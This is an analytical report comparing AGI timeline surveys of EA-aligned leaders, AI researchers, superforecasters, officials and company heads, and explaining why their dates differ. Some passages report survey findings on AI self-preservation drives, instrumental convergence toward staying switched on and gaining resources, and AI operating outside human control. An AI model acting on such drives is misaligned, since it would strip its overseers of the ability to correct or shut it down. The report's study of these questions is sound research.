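Surveys are better than signatures for comparing EA-aligned people with outside experts, and several groups have answered surveys since 2024. Their median dates for AGI, or something like it, range from about 2030 to the 2050s, but the definitions of AGI differed widely between surveys.

### What alignment researchers thought their colleagues expected

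In 2024 AE Studio, an organisation interested in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), ran separate online surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did other kinds of work. The alignment researchers rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that AGI would arrive within the next five years, then predicted how their community as a whole would answer. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but the researchers thought the community did. They made a similar mistake about superintelligence.

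If asked what their colleagues believed, these researchers would therefore have given dates that were too early. This may be one reason people inside and outside EA think the movement expects AGI almost immediately.

The result is still consistent with very short timelines. A researcher who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2031 could disagree with the statement. AE Studio reported no median year, so the survey shows only that most of these researchers did not think AGI by 2029 was likely.

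The sample was also loosely selected. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible one. One person admitted answering mainly to earn the donation for AI Safety Camp, a research programme with funding trouble, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only seven respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that about three quarters of the whole sample had worked on alignment for more than a year.

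The effective altruists in the other survey misjudged one another too. They rated AI risk as less promising than global health and animal welfare, but predicted that others in the movement would rank it at the top. A researcher who works on a larger survey of the movement disputed this, because the most engaged members in that survey do give AI risk high priority. AE Studio replied that one survey measured how promising people thought a cause was, and the other measured how many resources they thought it should get. Neither result shows when these effective altruists expect AGI.

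### The Summit on Existential Security

The best recent figure for EA-aligned people comes from February 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders of the field that studies threats to human survival. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 meeting, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer uses them. Attendees gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. For a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

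Attendees' 50% dates ranged from 2027 to 2045. One reader of the results pointed out that this range is narrow compared with the 2023 ESPAI survey, where the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation covered many decades. Individual attendees could still be very uncertain, even though their medians were close. For example, in a January 2026 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195.

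Attendees were much more worried than most of the groups in earlier surveys. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

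Critics replied quickly. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent people in the same circle, and then presented their answers as what leaders in AI safety think. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser conceded that the guests were selected, but said this seemed fair for an event on existential risk and doubted that the memos had much influence. The organiser said that attendees had voted on which memos to feature, and that many had probably finished the survey before reading any.

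The complaint about the memos was mainly about a different result, that attendees wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, so it hardly affects the dates. The complaint about invitations does affect them because, as another reader pointed out, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety at all. It is harder to tell how inviting a wider range of safety researchers would have moved the median. One commenter said such a survey should cover several groups, including MIRI's circle and academic machine learning. Adding more people from MIRI might have made the median earlier, and adding academics would probably have made it later.

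So 2033 is a good estimate of what a well-connected group of EA-aligned leaders expected in early 2026, but a poor estimate of what effective altruists in general expected.

### LEAP's experts and superforecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most useful outside comparison, because its members aren't all AI researchers. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the organisers can see whether individuals change their minds, whereas a new sample's answers could differ even if nobody had changed their mind.

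The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AI system had to pass three tests to count as AGI:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
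- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

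The latest date any of the 59 Summit attendees gave was 2045, so all of them expected AGI before the median LEAP expert did. However, the two groups were given different definitions of AGI.

LEAP's experts look much less sceptical when the question is about AI's effects. In the same wave, they estimated where AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' importance to society. On average, they gave it a 24% chance of being as important as agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and an 11% chance of reaching the level above, which includes the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, and superforecasters gave nearly the same figure. EA funders use a similar standard for transformative AI, and in 2021 Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

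These experts apparently think AI could change the world enormously without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%). The 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But an effective altruist who cares more about AI's effects than its abilities may disagree with LEAP's experts less than the AGI dates suggest.

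The experts' expectations had also risen. Among those who answered both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' expectations rose more, while the public's barely changed.

### A mistake in LEAP's 2025 results

An earlier LEAP figure still circulates but shouldn't be used. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

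LEAP had asked panelists to estimate what percentage of its members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened, not to estimate that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the EA Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters.

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. Her average expectation for the panel is

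0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Neither number matches her own 23%, and a reader who saw only her answer could not work out what she believed.

Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had answered it as if LEAP had asked for his own probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

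The LEAP team corrected its report to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that there may be no agreed way to decide in 2030 whether progress was rapid, but LEAP can count its members' votes and reward those who predicted them well. It added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted much of this, and suggested first asking panelists for their own probability, then asking a second question that LEAP can score.

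Correcting the wording doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, which many experts might think unlikely. A panelist who sees this as the slowest option may assume the organisers know progress will be at least that fast, and adjust their other answers upwards.

The 2026 question about AGI also depends on what LEAP's members will say, but it is less confusing because panelists gave the probability of one clear event, a majority agreeing that AGI exists. Still, an expert who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. LEAP's 2050 is therefore a forecast of when experts will recognise AGI, probably somewhat after it arrives.

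### Comparing 2033 with 2050

The Summit's 2033 and LEAP's 2050, 17 years apart, measure different things. Summit attendees gave the year by which they thought AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. LEAP's experts gave a year assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

To compare them, we need the year when the overall probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, that happens when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). LEAP's experts put that conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between those values, a straight line between the two dates gives about 2057. On this calculation the gap is 24 years.

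The estimate is rough because it joins the middle answers to separate questions, which may have come from different people. Imagine three experts:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Year, if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 2035 |
| Expert B | 80% | 2060 |
| Expert C | 40% | 2050 |
| Median of each column | 80% | 2050 |

None of the experts holds the combined view in the last row, and expert C's forecast never reaches 50% this century. The straight line is also a simplification. If the probability is more concentrated in the years just after 2050, F reaches 50% a little before 2057. Without each expert's full answers, the estimate can't be much more precise than the late 2050s. The superforecasters' overall median must also be later than 2047, but the published summary doesn't give the spread needed to calculate it.

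The groups also use different definitions, which complicates the comparison. The last column below shows how the gap would change if both groups had used the same rule on each point.

| | Summit | LEAP | Gap with the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | included | excluded | wider |
| Occupations | more than 90% of roles | every non-physical occupation | narrower |
| Tasks in each job | the whole job | at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | wider |
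| Quality | better than human workers | better than a 90th-percentile professional | narrower |
| Cost | less than human workers | up to five times the cost of human labour | wider |
| Evidence | machines that could do it | a product on sale that most panelists accept as AGI | narrower |

The Summit's date is later because its definition includes physical work, so robots have to be good enough to replace builders and waiters. One attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Another thought that more than a tenth of jobs need something like a human body, so the Summit's definition couldn't be met without robots. If the typical attendee would have given a date two years earlier for non-physical work, the Summit's date for that work would be about 2031.

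The effect of LEAP's stricter rules is harder to estimate in years. Someone who expects very fast progress will think that AI soon goes from matching an ordinary accountant to beating one of the best, while someone who expects slow progress may allow a decade or more for that, and longer still for the last few occupations. Researchers in a 2018 survey thought it would take 25 years to get from AI that could automate 90% of paid tasks to AI that could automate 99%. If LEAP's experts think the same way, the requirement to include "every" occupation could explain a large part of the gap.

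It probably can't explain all of the disagreement, because half of the differences in the table make the disagreement look smaller. ESPAI provides another check, because its question about full automation of labor describes an automatable job in almost the same words as the Summit's question. In December 2024, AI researchers gave 2098 as the date for automating every occupation, 65 years after the Summit's date for automating 90% of them. The last 10% would have to be extraordinarily hard to automate to explain a 65-year gap.

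### Other outside experts

In March 2025 the AAAI published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Writers often use this figure as evidence that experts expect AGI to take a long time, but the question was about methods, not dates. A researcher can think that AGI needs a new idea and also expect somebody to have it soon.

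Some researchers apparently believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it will arrive within five years or already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) gives the results. Just over 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Those three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% of respondents must have expressed both views.

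The median answer in that survey was three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031, earlier than the Summit's median. But the sample was small, and Cybernews used an easy definition. A system counted if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. More than a fifth of respondents thought existing systems could already do this, so many of them weren't forecasting anything like LEAP's AGI.

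American national security professionals, a group much further from AI research, gave almost the same date as the Summit. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents included retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials, and 87% had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, so the survey overlapped with LEAP's eighth wave.

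Their median date for AGI was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty of them said that AGI would never lead to it. The survey described AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and set no requirement about price or jobs. This could be easier to satisfy than LEAP's definition, because an official might count a system that knows as much as an expert in every subject but can't yet do the expert's job.

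The survey had some ties to the AI safety world. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2015 open letter and the call to ban superintelligence, supported it and was a partner in the project. The think tank found respondents through professional networks and recommendations, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI important may be over-represented. Still, these respondents had spent their careers in government, and few are likely to owe their jobs to EA. Their answers are better evidence than a list of famous signers that people outside the movement now expect AGI in the early 2030s.

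Most of the officials put the probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was much higher, at 33%, and a quarter of them put it at 75% or more. The Summit's 25% covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so it can't be compared directly with either number. Officials and EA-aligned leaders agreed about when AGI would arrive, but the officials seem to have found it easier to imagine people surviving a loss of control.

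Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to those of the professional forecasting community. They cite the AI Futures Project, which is part of the AI safety world, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This description is selective, because LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP. Because the institute helped to collect two dates that are decades apart, its own preferences are unlikely to explain either one.

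### Company leaders and the AI Futures Project

The heads of AI companies expect AGI earlier than any of the large expert panels. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has shortened his forecast twice in less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has spoken of AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything arriving in 2026 or 2027.

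Hassabis's December 2025 forecast is the fairest to compare with the Summit's, because he made it only two months earlier. He expected AGI in five to ten years, or roughly 2030 to 2035, and the middle half of the Summit's answers ran from 2031 to 2036. EA-aligned leaders and the head of one of the largest AI laboratories thus expected AGI at almost the same time.

The executives' dates are worth discounting somewhat, partly because their companies are raising money. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. The executives also tend to say when AGI "could" arrive, which may not be the year they think it becomes more likely than not.

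The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, gives some of the earliest dates of all. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median for AGI as 2027 in February 2024, 2028 a year later, and about 2030 in August 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter.

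The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

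The forecasters' main new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check most of what changed the forecasters' minds. Ajeya Cotra, who gave 2050 as her median for transformative AI in 2020 and now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

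Other close observers moved less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group was right to expect AI sooner, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, who listed unworried AI researchers in 2015, again argued against alarm in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the difference is growing.

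A machine that replaces AI researchers might not be able to replace lawyers or accountants, so that forecast can't be compared directly with LEAP's. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is close to what LEAP means by AGI. According to thezvi, the project's forecasters gave such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which was 14 months away. The median answers from LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance by 2039, which was 13 years away.

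### Which outsiders effective altruists now resemble

On dates alone, the Summit's attendees were much closer to company leaders than to LEAP's experts. Their date was four or five years later than Hassabis's most recent forecast, about 24 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, and within a year of the national security professionals' date. AI researchers in the December 2024 ESPAI survey gave 2042 for HLMI, which is nearer to the Summit's 2033 than to the LEAP experts' late 2050s, even though HLMI requires AI to do every task.

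The companies' agreement with the Summit's dates is weaker support than it seems, because the two groups are not fully independent. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and was one of the three friends whose opinions shaped Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, and DeepMind's founders helped organise FLI's 2015 conference. However, Legg had already published a date in the late 2020s by 2011, so he did not get his timeline from EA funders. The AI Futures Project belongs to the AI safety community, so it is not an outside check.

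Its newest dates also don't represent that whole community. Mother Jones reports that most people in it think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and describes the fear of a government overthrow by May 2027 as an outlier. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report, and some may also have changed their forecasts since then. Each date in the table reflects the group's view in the month it gave that date.

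| Group | Date asked | What has to arrive | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | 2024 | AGI within five years | none given; most did not expect it |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AAAI) | published March 2025 | AGI from scaling current methods | none given; 76% thought it unlikely |
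| Summit attendees | February 2026 | automation of over 90% of 2025 roles, including physical ones | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | same as LEAP experts | 2047 if before 2100 |
| US national security professionals | April–July 2026 | human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
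| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | about 2029–2031 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029, not stated as a median |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

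## Why the groups differ: who joins, whom they trust, and how much time they have spent on the question

The Summit attendees' median date for AGI was 2033. The LEAP experts' median was 2050 if AGI arrives this century, or about 2057 after including the chance that it doesn't. Different definitions probably can't explain the whole gap. Part of it may come from who goes into AI safety, whose forecasts they trust, what they have read, and who pays for their work. These influences don't show whether the early dates are right, because people can reach a correct belief for a poor reason.

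### Who joins the field

Someone who expects AGI in 2035 has a stronger reason to work on AI safety than someone who expects it in 2090. The median AGI forecast among people in the field would therefore be early even if none of them had ever changed a colleague's mind.

| Expects AGI in | Graduates | Share who join AI safety | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 2055 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
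| 2090 | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 |

The median graduate expects AGI in 2055, but the median among the 165 who join AI safety is 2035. So few people join that the median among the other 9,835 is still 2055. A survey of both groups would find a 20-year gap, but the gap would not be evidence about which group was right.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to AI researchers. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to study it, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialize in AGI. These groups' published predictions differ by decades. AI Impacts treated the gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, since real expertise might also produce them. It attributed most of the bias to the smaller, self-selected group because, as with the 9,835 graduates above, a large group's median barely changes when a few members leave.

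If this is right, the AI researchers who serve as outside experts also give dates that are too early, and comparing EA-aligned people with them makes EA-aligned people look less unusual than they are. But some evidence points against a large bias. AI Impacts noted that in one survey by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers. LEAP's superforecasters, few of whom chose a career in AI, gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did.

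Selection also explains some periods better than others. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he and Nick Bostrom, who ran the two best-known institutes in the field, expected HLMI later than AI scientists did. They had taken up the subject because the stakes were high, not because they thought time was short. Selection can't explain why people already in the field changed their forecasts. Ajeya Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 while working for the same funder. One reader criticised the Summit's guest list for favouring people with short timelines, but the list had nothing to do with Cotra's change.

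### Whom they trust

In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had suggested the survey, came next, followed or matched by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only a little.

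Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together with Cotra's "biological anchors" report because their views depend on similar assumptions and arguments. Karnofsky, for example, had used Cotra's report to decide which forecasts were reasonable. A forum user who deferred to all three would therefore have been relying on something closer to one source than to three independent ones.

The survey may understate how common deference was. One commenter thought people might not like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own, and suggested that the survey measured whom people claim to defer to. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular forecasters were themselves relying on the popular ones. Respondents also had to decide how much checking makes a borrowed opinion independent. The sample was small and self-selected, so although the results are a good guide to who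 was influential, they don't reliably show what share of the community was deferring.

Deference is often sensible. Cotra had spent far longer on the question than most of her readers, and those who adopted her date may well have improved on a guess. But it is a mistake to count those readers as extra evidence. Suppose that 40 of 100 forecasters had simply used Cotra's median. When she changed it in August 2022, a survey of the 100 would have shown 40 people changing their minds, although only Cotra had done any new work.

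Statisticians have a formula for a milder version of this problem, in which people don't copy one another but tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n forecasts is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Adding another 900 hardly changes that number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, but the Summit's attendees gave dates in a much narrower range than AI researchers do, as one would expect if they shared either sources or good evidence.

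Outside experts make shared mistakes too. AI researchers moved their combined date for HLMI by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after nearly all of them had seen the same new chatbots. So the 2,778 people who answered the 2023 survey did not form their views independently.

Clarke was surprised that respondents gave so little weight to the large surveys of AI researchers, but approved of their doing so, because many of the researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. If that attitude to the surveys was widespread, it helps explain how timelines in EA could become much shorter while the surveys' forecasts barely changed.

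### How much they have read and thought

Perhaps outsiders would agree with AI safety researchers if they knew the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts knew the ideas behind concern about existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

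One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on and gaining control of resources. Field's abstract reports that 21% of experts had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such terms. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

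Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But scepticism could equally cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the first argument convincing read more, while those who find it silly stop and never learn the vocabulary. The greater knowledge of those who were convinced is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The vocabulary test is limited evidence for other reasons too. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that may be due to the few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with terms from their own field, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization,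 a basic idea in machine learning theory. And 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so many had come across the idea behind instrumental convergence, or thought of it themselves, without knowing the term.

Field also ran a small experiment that gave each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. None had a clear effect on respondents' beliefs. The readings took less than five minutes, so the experiment shows only that a brief introduction doesn't persuade many people.

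Field didn't ask when respondents expected AGI, so these results are much more about worry than dates. The closest question to one about timelines was whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". 42% agreed that it is, but the answer also depends on how long a person thinks safety research will take. A better clue is whether respondents thought existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, because someone who thinks it needs a new method will usually allow extra years for finding it. Only 27% thought existing methods could, and safety researchers were much more likely to think so than academics or people in industry.

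### When sceptics study the question for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a stronger test of the exposure explanation. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters had thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did, and the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before. So the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

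*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two groups barely moved towards each other. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the sceptics had not simply failed to understand the concerned group's arguments.

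Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Its members also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI doing something dangerous.

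Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about timing. Both groups put the chance of AI that beats humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. But the median year they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on a forum summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), objected that this question mixes the power of AI with other matters, such as whether people who follow the advice of trustworthy AIs are still in charge. The 405-year gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in AGI timelines. Some sceptics expected very capable AI this century but thought it would still lack physical abilities, or would need people for many remaining tasks.

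The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. Even so, spending 80 hours on these arguments, far more than the typical AI researcher has, made almost no difference to how worried the sceptics were.

Time spent studying AI may have more effect on forecast dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation within EA, compares two groups of forecasters. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. But Samotsvety made that forecast in 2023, after ChatGPT was released, and its 2022 forecast had put AGI later. Its members had also chosen to study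 AI, so selection could explain part of the difference.

### Who pays for the surveys

People and organisations close to EA pay for most of the research that measures how unusual EA's timelines are. Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. AI Impacts lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and FHI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) among its past supporters. It does its new work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that AI Impacts receive $112,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz.

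The Forecasting Research Institute has received much more. Open Philanthropy first recommended about $6.3 million over three years, then another $10.08 million over three more, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*. A separate grant of $1.07 million was for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects, a description that fits LEAP. The three grants total about $17.5 million.

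Funding could influence which questions a survey contains, how its makers define AGI, whom they invite and which result they put first. The choice of which result to put first matters a great deal, because in the 2023 ESPAI survey researchers' date for HLMI was 69 years earlier than their date for full automation of labor. But funders can't easily influence respondents' answers, and AI Impacts' checks on who replied in 2023 found no large distortion of the dates.

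The results are the best evidence against a bias towards early dates. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave much later dates than EA-aligned leaders did. An institute that wanted to make its main funder's circle look normal would have had little reason to publish those results. The results don't rule out subtler effects, such as a habit of asking about extinction more often than about unemployment.

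Shared funding is a bigger problem when someone counts EA-aligned forecasts as separate confirmations. In the same 2026 round, the fund recommended $1,305,000 from Tallinn for the AI Futures Project and at least $775,000 for METR, whose report on Anthropic did most to shorten the project's timelines. Tallinn also co-founded CSER and helped pay for FLI's 2015 conference. An outsider who cites all four groups is citing people whom the same donor chose to support, although this is no sign that he told anyone what to conclude.

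Company leaders have a more direct interest in short timelines. An executive who says that AGI is three years away gives investors a reason to put money in now and engineers a reason to join. Safety groups have a weaker interest of the same kind, since donors give more readily to prevent a disaster that seems close. People with such an interest may be sincere and may know more than anyone else. Their interest still matters because they might well have said the same thing if AGI were far away.

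### How much agreement should count

Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability given new evidence, shows how strongly a list of people who have given warnings supports a claim. The rule is simplest with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4). The odds after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the person would give the warning if the claim is true, divided by the chance that they would give it if the claim is false.

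Suppose five people each give a warning that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the warnings are independent, they multiply the odds that the claim is true by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If four of the five only repeat the first, the odds just double, because those four would give the same warning whether or not the claim was true. Most real cases fall between these two. The table starts from a probability of 20%.

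| Five warnings | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a ratio of 2 | 32 | 89% |
| One with a ratio of 2, four repeating it | 2 | 33% |
| One with a ratio of 2, four that each add a ratio of 1.2 | about 4.1 | 51% |
| Independent, each with a ratio of 1.1 | about 1.6 | 29% |

The third row fairly represents the famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 as evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. Hawking, Musk and Gates all had links to Bostrom's book or the safety institutes, but each could have rejected the arguments. Their warnings are therefore stronger evidence than a single warning, but weaker than three independent ones.

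Their warnings are closer to the last row as evidence that AGI is near. A warning without a date has a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, so even five independent ones would hardly change the odds. Musk gave early dates, but he attributed his knowledge to DeepMind, so he adds little evidence to a list that includes its co-founder Shane Legg.

An executive's forecast can also be weak evidence because the executive might have made it whether or not it was true. If the head of an AI company had a 90% chance of predicting AGI within five years when that was true and an 80% chance when it was false, the prediction should raise the odds by a factor of only 1.125. A forecast against the speaker's interest, such as an AI company telling its investors that AGI is 30 years away, is much stronger evidence.

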